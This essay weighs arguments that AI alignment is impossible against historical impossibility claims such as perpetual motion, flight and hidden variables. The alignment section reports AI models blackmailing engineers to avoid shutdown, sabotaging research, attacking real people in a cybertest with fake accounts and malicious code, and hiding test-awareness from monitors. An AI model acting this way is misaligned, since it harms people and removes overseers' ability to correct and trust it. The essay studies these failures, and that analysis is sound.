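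Neither example helps people recognise an aligned system. A candidate's spotless record can't show how they would use power they have never had, and an AI system's clean test results have the same weakness. People would also need to check that the simulation had copied a person's character as well as their conversation. They would have one advantage over people who test neural networks, because they know a lot about how human kindness develops and when it fails. That advantage counts slightly against the certified-system reading, but nothing else in the examples does.

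### Motives that survive being understood

Some people use their intelligence to look after much weaker beings, as parents do for babies and conservationists do for frogs that will never repay them. Humanity treats animals much worse overall, but these cases show that high ability and care for the weak can go together. Whether that could remain true far above the human level depends on how closely ability and goals are connected.

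A chess engine's goal is separate from its ability to pursue that goal. The engine searches through possible moves and picks the one with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search looks just as skillfully for the quickest way to lose. The orthogonality thesis is the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It implies that a kind system need not become unkind as it gets more intelligent, though people usually cite it as a warning that intelligence alone won't make a system kind. The thesis doesn't show how to give a system the right goal, and a trained neural network doesn't store its goals in a separate piece of code as the engine does.

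A superhuman system might also come to understand why its designers gave it a motive, and then discard that motive. Human drives are a partial test of this worry. People can learn that their attachment to a partner or a child depends on hormones such as oxytocin, and that natural selection spread such attachments because they led to more surviving descendants. Hardly anyone who learns this tries to get rid of the attachment. These drives are also much simpler than the minds they motivate, which counts against Yampolskiy's argument that whatever controls a system must be at least as smart as it is. Once a mind fully understands a motive and chooses to keep it, becoming more intelligent may not give it a new reason to reconsider.

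Minds judge changes to their motives by the motives they already have. Most parents would refuse a pill that ended their love for their child, even if it also ended their worry. For the same reason, a misaligned system would probably resist correction.

The example of human evolution is less encouraging about whether designers will get the motives they want. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who use contraception, and few men try to donate as much sperm as they can. Human drives lasted, but they don't reliably aim at leaving more descendants. Unlike natural selection, designers can deliberately inspect and correct a system, but an AI system might be able to rewrite its own motives, which people mostly can't do. People do try to remove drives that they dislike, such as addictions. So motives can last in a mind that understands them if it approves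 of them, which weakens the existence reading. But this doesn't show how to tell whether a particular system approves of its motives or only behaves as if it does.

### Training that carried over to new situations

Research on current models shows how far developers can get with existing methods. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies had blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this behaviour from older models of Anthropic's Claude. Their scenarios gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average. They then trained copies of it on different data, measuring the amount in tokens (words or parts of words).

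| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI refuses to misbehave | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with answers that also reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which a user has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

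The advice conversations look very different from the test, because the AI doesn't face a dilemma itself and takes no actions. But training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and the model trained on them also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

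In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Training on examples that resembled the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

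These results count against Yao's suggestion that training undermines safety by rewarding broad patterns. The model learned a broad pattern of reasoning about ethics and became safer in situations that the training had not covered.

Developers also have some influence over which of several possible lessons a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the specification. This fits Santos-Grueiro's point that examples alone don't determine what a system will do elsewhere, and shows that earlier training, which developers control, can help determine it.

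Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they didn't test, and have no systematic evidence about how their methods scale. Another possible explanation of their results is that the training made the models better at noticing contrived dilemmas. The models had finished their basic training before the blackmail scenarios were published, so they couldn't have read about them, but they might still have recognised that the scenarios were artificial.

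### Good behaviour when a model suspects a test

In July 2026, another Claude model, Mythos 5, attacked real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its standard practice, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

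*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on a simulated recreation of the test, made for AISI. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A system that can work out which actions would harm people may therefore still take them. The lookup table shows that a machine could act on correct judgements about what is good for people, but current training doesn't reliably produce such a machine.

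Newer models behaved better in this kind of test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. The disagreement is hard to settle because models now so often suspect that they are being tested. In a test described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

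Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test runs, but writes in 960 of them that it suspects a test. If the 1,000 runs were a fair sample of its real use, testers could be 95% confident that it misbehaves in less than about 0.3% of cases. But if only the other 40 runs show how it acts when it thinks nobody is testing it, the limit rises to about 7%. That limit is too high if the model also suspects a test during much of its real use, because the test runs would then resemble real use. It is too low if the model sometimes suspects a test without writing this down.

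The second possibility is becoming more likely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team therefore wants to inspect models' internal activity directly. If that works, people could detect misaligned reasoning that models don't write out.

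Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training carries over and some doesn't. But it means that developers can't yet reliably predict which training will carry over. This gap in present knowledge doesn't imply either the existence reading or the certified-system reading.

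### From weaker systems to superhuman ones

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Both views are reasonable, because good reasons for trusting weak systems may not apply to strong ones.

The clearest example of a safe AI system is one that is safe because it can't do much damage. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently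 ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could veto or redact their review but removed nothing. Capabilities are growing, so this reason for low risk won't last.

Anthropic also bases its argument partly on experience with earlier models, which makes severe hidden misalignment in newer ones seem unlikely. The company acknowledges limitations to this argument, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

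Success in aligning weaker systems is evidence that superhuman ones can be aligned only to the extent that this success would be less likely if they couldn't be. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that people can align superhuman systems by extending current methods. If people can, they expect success on today's models with 90% probability. If people can't, they still expect success with 60% probability, since weaker systems may be easier to align. Success should then raise their credence to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 60%, while failure should lower it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. Success therefore raises their credence by less than failure would lower it. Anyone who would become more pessimistic after a failure should become at least a little more optimistic after a success.

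The 60% matters most in this calculation. If it were 89%, success would barely change anyone's mind. Yampolskiy, for instance, already accepts that people can control simple AI, so good behaviour from weak systems doesn't contradict his view. The number would be lower, and the evidence stronger, if the tests more closely resembled the superhuman case.

One test of an alignment method is whether it still works on larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery of users. The best methods beat those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each. They also worked on tests that the agents had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Five increases of that size would make a model about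 2,300 times larger. If a method had a 90% chance of still working after each increase, it would have a 59% chance of working after all five. But size is not the same as ability, and the study covered only failures that existing benchmarks could measure.

Measurement is likely to be a bigger problem with superhuman systems. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with a preference model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. This worked even worse than the simple filter behind the 15% result, and they think this was because the preference model was a poor judge of these dilemmas. Developers of superhuman systems may often have no judge that is good enough. Bad goals are also harder to notice than poor skills. A system that reasons badly keeps failing at its tasks, so its developers, or the system itself, will try to improve it, but nothing prompts a correction when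 a system with slightly wrong goals succeeds at everything it attempts, as it may.

The situation will also be less familiar. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to training a network to recognise forks. A new but similar fork is an easy test, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is a hard one. Most tests of AI models are like the easy test, but going from a chatbot to a system that runs much of the world is like the hard one. Broader training can bring unusual cases closer to familiar ones, as training on the advice conversations seems to have done for blackmail.

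Broader training may not be enough for situations where a system really could take power from people. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) calls these situations "dangerous inputs". His plan starts with making a system follow instructions on safe inputs, where going rogue isn't a real option. That good behaviour then has to carry over to dangerous inputs. Developers can simulate a dangerous input, but a capable system may recognise the simulation. They can't safely test the system on a real one, because if it failed, it might already have taken power.

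## What happened to impossibility claims in other fields?

Remmelt Ellen defends Landry's argument that selection would turn any self-sufficient machine ecosystem against people. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen suggests that long-term safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be "the perpetual motion machine of our time". By AGI Ellen means machinery that learns and can maintain and replace its own parts without people, so the suggestion is a form of the existence reading limited to that kind of system. Ellen allows that safe AGI could turn out to be possible, since flying machines once seemed impossible too.

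In December 1848 Scientific American, in a piece reproduced by the bookseller Ptak, called flying machines and perpetual motions "very old and unfortunate acquaintances". A flying machine worked fifty-five years later, but nobody has ever built a perpetual motion machine. Counting failed attempts in 1848 would not have shown which one was possible. The reasons for thinking each impossible were very different, as were the reasons behind other famous claims of impossibility.

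### Squaring the circle and perpetual motion

On 3 May 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop examining attempts to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. According to Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, the Academy also banned proposals for trisecting angles and for perpetual motion. It had received more than 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686. The paper that prompted the vote came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who made π equal to 256/81, or about 3.16, by assuming that the square root of a quantity was an eighth of it.

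The academicians had no proof that the problem was unsolvable. In 1701 their journal had remarked that geometers would long ago have declared it impossible if they were willing to go by strong likelihood. In 1775 the Academy gave four reasons for the ban:

- James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown that a related, more general problem about sectors of circles was unsolvable.
- Seventy years of experience had shown that criticising false solutions did not discourage the people who sent them.
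- There was a false rumour that governments had promised large rewards for a solution.
- The obsession had ruined families.

Only the first reason bears on whether a solution exists, and it did not amount to a proof for the whole circle. The ban was a decision about how academicians should spend their time.

They turned out to be right, though the proof took another 107 years. Someone who starts from a length of 1 and uses a compass and an unmarked ruler can only add, subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots. Every length this produces solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, as √2 solves x² − 2 = 0. A square with the same area as a circle of radius 1 has sides of length √π. In 1882 Ferdinand Lindemann proved that π solves no such equation. It follows that √π doesn't either, so no construction with those tools can produce the square, including constructions nobody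 has tried.

Lindemann's theorem did not hinder surveyors and engineers, because they only needed a good approximation of π. The fraction 355/113 differs from π by less than three ten-millionths. Using it to calculate the area of a circle one kilometre in radius gives an error of about a quarter of a square metre. Similarly, Yampolskiy's claim that no AI can be 100% safe could be true even if AI can be made as safe as people need.

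Perpetual motion is a more worrying comparison, because a machine that gave out free energy would have been very useful. A typical design was a wheel with weights that swung outwards on one side, so that side always seemed heavier. But a weight of mass m that falls through a height h releases energy mgh, where g is the strength of gravity, and lifting it back takes the same amount by any route. After a full turn every weight is back where it started, so the wheel has gained no energy from gravity and has lost some to friction.

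Hermann von Helmholtz extended this kind of bookkeeping to heat, electricity and magnetism in a lecture in Berlin in July 1847. In *On the Conservation of Force*, he adopted the principle as a premise, worked out its consequences and compared them with experiments. According to Bowler and Morus (2020), he said that interest in perpetual motion helped drive the discovery that energy is conserved. So the failed machines helped suggest the law, but physicists trust it because it also correctly predicts other things, such as how much heat a given amount of work produces.

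Conservation of energy allows a ship's engine to run on heat drawn from the sea, but the second law of thermodynamics rules this out if the engine has nowhere colder to dump its waste heat. An engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of its heat into work, where T₁ is the temperature of the heat source and T₂ is the temperature of the place where the engine dumps waste heat, both measured from absolute zero. If the sea and the air are both at 290 kelvin (17 °C), the fraction is 1 − 290/290 = 0, so the engine can do no work.

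Ellen asks whether testing one possibly safe AGI design after another would differ in any essential way from medieval inventors' attempts to build perpetual motion wheels. Progress in alignment research isn't a sufficient reply. An inventor who fitted better bearings got a wheel that turned for longer, and might have thought success was close, though no wheel ever gave out more energy than it took in. Better behaviour from today's AI models could be misleading in the same way. A stronger reply is that a well-tested law explains why every such wheel fails, whereas nobody has found a law implying that every AI design must fail.

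### Theorems that people work around

Ellen's other examples of unsolvable problems include one about databases that store copies of the same data on several computers. If the network between the computers breaks, no such database can both answer every request and guarantee that every answer is up to date. Banks work within this limit by choosing which property to give up, and for how long. A cash machine that loses contact with its bank can refuse to pay out, or it can allow a small withdrawal and settle the accounts later.

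People work around the halting problem too. Turing's theorem rules out a method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it will stop, but tools called termination provers often succeed with the programs people write. A termination prover looks for a whole number that shrinks on every pass through a loop and can't fall below zero. For example, a program can find the largest whole number that divides both 48 and 18 by repeatedly replacing the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. The pair becomes 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0. The smaller number falls every time, so the program must stop, whatever positive whole numbers it starts with.

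In the 2000s researchers at Microsoft built Terminator, a tool for proving that code will finish running, and used it on device drivers, the programs that connect hardware to an operating system. A driver that never finishes can freeze the whole computer. Provers like Terminator may fail to reach an answer, as one would on a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A developer who gets no answer can rewrite the code until the prover succeeds.

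Computer viruses are a closer comparison with misaligned AI, because people design them to escape detection. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that no program can correctly tell every virus from every harmless program. He defined a virus as a program that can infect others by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. His proof, which resembles Turing's, uses a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as not a virus. In five trial attacks on a Unix system, Cohen gained full control within an hour every time, and once in under five minutes. He concluded that the only provably safe policy was to isolate computers from one another.

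The same paper also gives a reason for optimism, because for any particular virus there is a detector that catches it. One of Cohen's example viruses marked infected files with the first line "1234567", so a computer that refused to run files with that first line was immune. An attacker could change the line to "123456", and a defender could then update the check. Cohen suggested that people might accept some false alarms and some missed viruses in order to catch most of them. Antivirus companies do roughly this. They look for known patterns and suspicious behaviour and send out frequent updates. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list more undecidable tasks, such as detecting programs that misbehave only when something triggers them, and then discuss what analysts can do in practice.

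The comparison is only partly reassuring for AI. Suppose 1,000 malicious files reach a company in a year and its scanner stops 99% of them. Ten get through, and the company restores the affected computers from backups. If any one of the ten could destroy the company for good, a 99% success rate would not be good enough. A better model for dangers of that kind is to let computers run only programs on an approved list, as some organisations already do. This keeps out an unknown virus without anyone having to recognise it, just as a gatekeeper who demands a proof of safety keeps out Pérez-Acle's adversarial programs. It also keeps out harmless programs that nobody has approved.

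### Von Neumann's proof against hidden variables

An impossibility theorem can also be correct but misleading if one of its assumptions is unnecessary. Quantum mechanics often predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. Some physicists, including Albert Einstein, suspected that this description was incomplete and that further facts, called hidden variables, determined each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to rule out hidden variables.

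One of von Neumann's assumptions was that averages add up. If Exp(R) is the average result of measuring a quantity R, the assumption is that

Exp(aR + bS) = a·Exp(R) + b·Exp(S)

for any numbers a and b, even if nobody can measure R and S at the same time. This is true of averages in quantum mechanics. But if hidden variables determine every result, a single case has only one possible result for each quantity, so the average is that result and the rule has to hold for individual results as well.

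*On the Impossible Pilot Wave* (Bell 1982) uses electron spin to show that hidden variables can't satisfy von Neumann's rule. Measuring an electron's spin in any direction gives either +½ or −½. The spin in the direction halfway between x and y is (Sx + Sy)/√2, where Sx and Sy are the spins along x and y. Von Neumann's rule requires the values assigned by hidden variables to add in the same way, so ±½ would have to equal (±½ ± ½)/√2. The right-hand side can only be 0 or about ±0.71, so no choice of signs works, and hidden variables are impossible if the rule must hold.

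John Bell had already explained why it need not hold. In *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966), he points out that measuring spin in three directions takes three separate experiments, with the magnet turned a different way each time. Since nobody could obtain the three results together, they need not satisfy a simple sum. Hidden variables only have to give the right averages over many particles. In Bell's example for a single particle, one hidden number between −½ and ½ determines every result, and averaging over that number gives exactly the predictions of quantum mechanics.

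According to Mermin and Schack's *Homer nodded* (2018), Grete Hermann had made the same criticism in 1935, but few people noticed. In 1952 David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables, based on an idea Louis de Broglie had proposed in 1927. It matched the predictions of quantum mechanics for particles moving much more slowly than light. Bell later wrote of Bohm's papers, "I saw the impossible done".

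Historians and physicists still disagree about what von Neumann thought he had proved. Dieks argues in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018) that he meant to exclude only hidden variables that fit the mathematical structure of quantum mechanics, and that leading physicists in the 1950s understood this. Jeffrey Bub defended von Neumann earlier, in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (2010). Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann wrote that quantum mechanics would have to be "objectively false" for a hidden-variable theory to be possible, and that he overlooked the option of dropping the rule about averages for individual cases. Even on Dieks's reading, the proof doesn't support the broad conclusion many people drew from it. In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, Mermin describes generations of students who gave up on hidden variables because they had heard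 that von Neumann had proved them impossible.

Thornley's theorem about off-switches could be avoided in the same way. Unlike von Neumann's followers, Thornley looked for a way around the theorem himself, and proposed agents that violate one of its axioms.

Bell also examined a stronger proof, based on the work of the mathematician Andrew Gleason, which seemed to avoid von Neumann's mistake because it assumes that averages add up only for quantities that people can measure together. But Bell found that it relied on an unstated assumption, that the result of a measurement doesn't depend on what else people measure alongside it. He had become suspicious because "so much follows from such apparently innocent assumptions". For the same reason, any short proof that alignment is impossible deserves a hard look.

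The search for hidden variables did lead to a real limit. In 1964 Bell proved that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its hidden variables act only locally, meaning that what someone does to one particle can't instantly affect a distant one. Bell's theorem doesn't rule out Bohm's theory, because its particles affect one another at a distance. The theorem has held up, and Ellen includes local hidden-variable theories among the problems that turned out to be unsolvable. So a flawed argument for impossibility can be followed by a sound one with a narrower conclusion, and this could happen with alignment too.

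### Flight and noisy telephone lines

In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a September 1901 magazine article, the astronomer Simon Newcomb compared the dream of flying with the dream of squaring the circle. His main argument was that doubling a flying machine's length, width and height multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Newcomb concluded that the first successful machine would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought carrying a person would require "some new metal or some new force".

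On 22 October 1903 Newcomb repeated his doubts in another magazine, *The Independent*. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks later. In a telegram reproduced in *The Achievement of Flight*, Orville Wright told his father about four flights that morning, the longest lasting 57 seconds. According to William Beaty's 1999 post to a physics mailing list, *Re: Newcomb's paper*, Newcomb was still writing in 1906 that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could carry people long distances through the air, and that this was as well demonstrated as any physical fact could be. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted his words after a pilot had flown from St. Louis to New York.

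Newcomb was right that size makes flight harder, but he mistook this difficulty for a barrier. The lift from a wing grows with its area and with the square of its speed. If the larger machine has twice as much weight on each square metre of wing, it can stay up by flying √2 times as fast, which takes about 41% more engine power per kilogram. Beaty recalls an analysis that blamed Newcomb's failure mainly on not foreseeing how light petrol engines would become. The Wrights built their aircraft mostly from wood and cotton, and it weighed about 340 kg with its pilot.

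Newcomb also thought that any engine failure would be fatal, because a flying machine would drop "like a wounded bird". In fact, a pilot whose engine stops can often glide to a landing. Many pessimists about alignment similarly assume that people could not recover from the first serious failure. They may be right, but the chance of recovery depends partly on how people design and use the AI system.

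Birds showed that heavy objects could fly, but Newcomb argued in his 1903 article that this did not prove a man could. He was right that success on a small scale doesn't guarantee success on a larger one, and the same is true of alignment. Kind, intelligent people and well-behaved chatbots exist, but nobody knows whether a far more capable system could be as safe. Still, inventors of flying machines had an example in nature of what they wanted to make, which builders of perpetual motion machines never had.

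A less famous mistake was about sending messages over noisy lines. Before 1948 engineers generally believed that such communication could become almost perfectly reliable only by becoming almost infinitely slow. Suppose noise flips each 0 or 1 sent over a line with a probability of 10%. If the sender repeats every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, the error rate falls to 2.8%, but the message becomes three times as long. Getting the error rate below one in a billion this way takes 35 copies of each digit.

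In 1948 Claude Shannon proved them wrong. Every noisy line has a capacity, and below it the error rate can be as small as anyone likes without any further loss of speed. For this line, the capacity is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53

digits of message for each digit sent. So the sender needs fewer than two transmitted digits for each digit of the message, instead of 35, provided that the code works on long blocks of digits at once. Shannon also proved that nobody can communicate reliably at any speed above the capacity. He replaced a vague limit that was wrong with an exact one that was right.

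Shannon proved that good codes exist without finding one. He imagined choosing a code at random and showed that the average error rate over all the possible choices was tiny. At least one code must be as good as the average. Engineers did not find practical codes that came close to the limit until the 1990s. An indirect proof might similarly show that an aligned superhuman system is possible. It would refute the existence reading, but people might still need decades to build the system.

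### Three tests for an argument that alignment is impossible

These cases suggest three questions to ask about any claim of impossibility.

1. Is it precise about what would count as success, and about which methods it covers?
2. Do its premises come from mathematics or from well-tested laws?
3. Does it cover the version of the problem that people need to solve?

The case against perpetual motion passes all three tests. Lindemann's theorem passes them for anyone who wants an exact construction, but an approximation is enough for most people. The theorems about halting and viruses fail the third test, because people don't need a method that works on every program. Von Neumann's argument fails the second, because nothing in physics required his rule to hold for individual results. Newcomb's fails it too, because he treated his guesses about engines and materials as established facts. The engineers'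 belief about noisy lines was never a precise claim, and it rested on experience with poor codes.

The main arguments about alignment fare as follows.

| Argument | Precise? | Sound premises? | Covers what people need? | Most similar case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues: no program can decide, for every program, whether it will harm people | Yes | Yes, for their idealised machine | No, developers only need to judge the systems they want to run | Cohen's virus theorem |
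| Santos-Grueiro: tests can't separate hypotheses that agree in every test | Yes | Yes | Partly, because researchers can also look inside a system | Von Neumann's proof |
| Thornley: agents that satisfy certain axioms will often interfere with their off-switch | Yes | Yes, but designers may be able to drop an axiom | Partly, because it applies only to such agents | Von Neumann's proof |
| Yampolskiy: no superintelligence can be completely safe and completely under control | Mostly | Partly, since he relies on untested claims about gaps in intelligence | Only if people need certainty | Squaring the circle |
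| Landry and Ellen: self-sufficient machines will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable | Partly | No, the key step has no published proof | Only for self-sufficient machines | Newcomb on flight |

None of the five arguments passes all three tests. Those with the firmest mathematics apply to a problem that people can partly avoid, while those that address the problem people actually face depend on premises that nobody has established.

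Ellen's plan for a future proof is better than the existing arguments. The plan is to define "control", "AGI" and "stays safe", state the rules that any such system must obey, and derive a contradiction. One of Ellen's definitions fits the third test well. AGI is "uncontainable" if nobody can establish by any means that the long-term risk of human extinction is below some reasonable limit. This definition doesn't demand complete safety, and a proof that all superhuman systems are uncontainable would establish the certified-system reading.

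Ellen's post contains definitions and informal arguments but no formal derivation. It lists limits on how well a machine can sense, model, simulate and correct its effects on the world, and some of these are as real as Newcomb's arithmetic about weight and wings. As Ellen says, though, no method of control is ever complete, and the question is whether the possible control exceeds the necessary control. Newcomb went wrong by identifying an obstacle without checking whether inventors could overcome it. Nobody has yet measured how much control of AGI is possible or how much is necessary, so it would be easy to make the same mistake.

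Bell's own case taught him to test general reasoning against simple models. The same test can quickly catch bad arguments about alignment. The chess engine that discards illegal moves is a test of Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument about prediction, and the network that reads handwriting is a test of Yao's argument about learning from examples. An argument that fails on a simple system needs at least one more premise about what makes superhuman systems different.

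These tests measure how well supported a claim is, and a badly supported claim can still be true. The academicians of 1701 would have failed the second test, but they were right about the circle. The weaknesses in the table are therefore reasons not to treat alignment as proved impossible, but they are only weak evidence that it is possible.

### Why nobody can read a probability off these cases

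The fraction of famous impossibility claims that turned out to be wrong is a poor guide to whether alignment is solvable, because people don't remember such claims at random. Suppose experts made 1,000 claims of impossibility, of which 900 were right and 100 were wrong. If people remember one in five of the wrong ones, because they make good stories, and one in a hundred of the right ones, they will remember 20 wrong claims and 9 right ones. About 69% of the claims they remember will be wrong, compared with 10% of all the claims.

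Stories about impossibility claims can also get exaggerated in retelling. According to *Lord Kelvin citáty*, a Czech page of quotations, the physicist Lord Kelvin's famous declaration that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible is a distortion of a letter he wrote in December 1896. In it, he declined to join the Aeronautical Society and said he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in any kind of flight except ballooning. This expressed his own lack of confidence and did not rule anything out. The same page still lists a Czech version of the famous remark among his best-known sayings, dated 1895.

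Mathematics has the opposite bias, because proofs of impossibility get names and a place in textbooks, while mathematicians forget most informal guesses that something can't be done. Ellen's list of unsolvable problems draws mainly on famous impossibility proofs. A list of embarrassing predictions would give the opposite impression of how often impossibility claims are right.

Any such list also leaves out unsettled claims. A single success can refute a false claim of impossibility, as the flight at Kitty Hawk did, but confirming a true one takes a proof. The proof that the circle can't be squared came in 1882, more than two thousand years after the Greeks posed the problem. So true claims of impossibility may be overrepresented among the unsettled ones, which include the claim that alignment is impossible.

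## How do mathematicians put probabilities on unproven statements?

Mathematicians often call an unproved statement "probably true". They have to make such judgements because a hard theorem can take years to prove, and nobody wants to spend those years on a false statement. Nobody has proved or refuted the claim that alignment is unsolvable either, so mathematicians' practice is a natural model for giving it a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability.

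Putting a probability on an unproven mathematical statement is puzzling because the statement is already either true or false. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some particular even number is a counterexample. Chance isn't involved, so it isn't obvious what a 90% credence in the conjecture could mean.

### What a 90% credence means

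If someone tosses a coin and covers it, a person who hasn't seen how it landed can still reasonably give heads a probability of 50%. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023) gives an arithmetical version in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* He takes the number formed by the 201st to 205th digits of 2^1200 and adds it to 1,000,000. Before doing the calculation, he gave the result a 7% chance of being prime, because about 7% of the whole numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime. The digits were 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime. Gowers still thinks 7% was a sensible figure, because he could have picked the digits by many similar rules, and about 7% of those rules would have produced a prime.

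Goldbach's conjecture doesn't obviously belong to a group like this. James Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, offers a different account, called logical probability, in which a body of evidence supports a conclusion to a fixed degree as a matter of logic, whether the subject is a criminal trial or a theorem. But the axioms of arithmetic may already imply Goldbach's conjecture, in which case its probability given the axioms should be 1. Franklin replies that two statements can have more than one logical relation. Before the Greeks developed geometry, someone who had measured many triangles with equal sides, and always found equal angles, had good evidence that the next such triangle would have equal angles too. The later proof added a stronger logical relation without removing the earlier one.

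The ordinary rules of probability require a person to assign probability 1 to anything that follows logically from their beliefs, so being 90% confident in a statement provable from those beliefs breaks the rules. That confidence only makes sense for someone who hasn't worked out all the consequences of their beliefs, which is true of everyone. Gowers calls mathematicians' reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because they revise their confidence roughly in line with probability theory but express it in vague terms such as "almost certainly" instead of numbers.

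His own proposal is that these judgements are about whether certain arguments exist. He relies on what he calls the no-miracle principle, that an apparent miracle in mathematics always has a reason. A miracle here is something that is easy to describe but looks extremely unlikely given what people know. For example, it would be a miracle if the digit 7 stopped appearing in π after some point. Nobody has proved that this doesn't happen, but it would need an explanation, and mathematicians have never found one for any comparable number. So, on his account, "7 almost certainly keeps appearing" means that few miracles of this kind have explanations, and therefore few of them happen.

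A judgement like this can be reasonable and still wrong. The number e^(π√163) equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Someone who knew no advanced number theory would put the chance of such a number falling that close to a whole number at around one in a trillion. The reason it does involves a special property of 163. Gowers accepts that the low estimate would have been sensible for someone who didn't know that reason.

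### Pólya's rules

In 1954 the mathematician George Pólya described patterns that mathematicians follow when they weigh evidence short of proof, and both Franklin and Gowers build on them. Suppose that a conjecture A implies some other statement B, and that B turns out to be true. A then becomes more credible, and it gains more if B was unlikely in itself. Gowers derives this from Bayes's formula:

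P(A given B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)]

Let the credence in A start at 50%. If B had only a 1% chance of being true when A is false, confirming B raises the credence in A to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 99%. If B had a 95% chance of being true anyway, confirming it raises the credence to only 0.5/(0.5 + 0.475), or about 51%. So a passed test raises credence much only if a false conjecture would probably have failed it.

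Franklin points out that in this kind of learning, someone who starts with a probability of exactly 0 or 1 will keep it whatever the evidence. So anyone who wants to learn from future evidence about alignment has to avoid both.

### The case for Goldbach's conjecture

Gowers, drawing on the philosopher Alan Baker, thinks the lack of any exception below 4 × 10^18 should by itself raise confidence in the conjecture only modestly, because almost all whole numbers are far larger than any that people can check. Franklin gives an example of how small numbers can mislead. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below x, and the estimate is too high in every case anyone has calculated. But J. E. Littlewood proved that the true count eventually overtakes the estimate, apparently at a number too large for computers to check.

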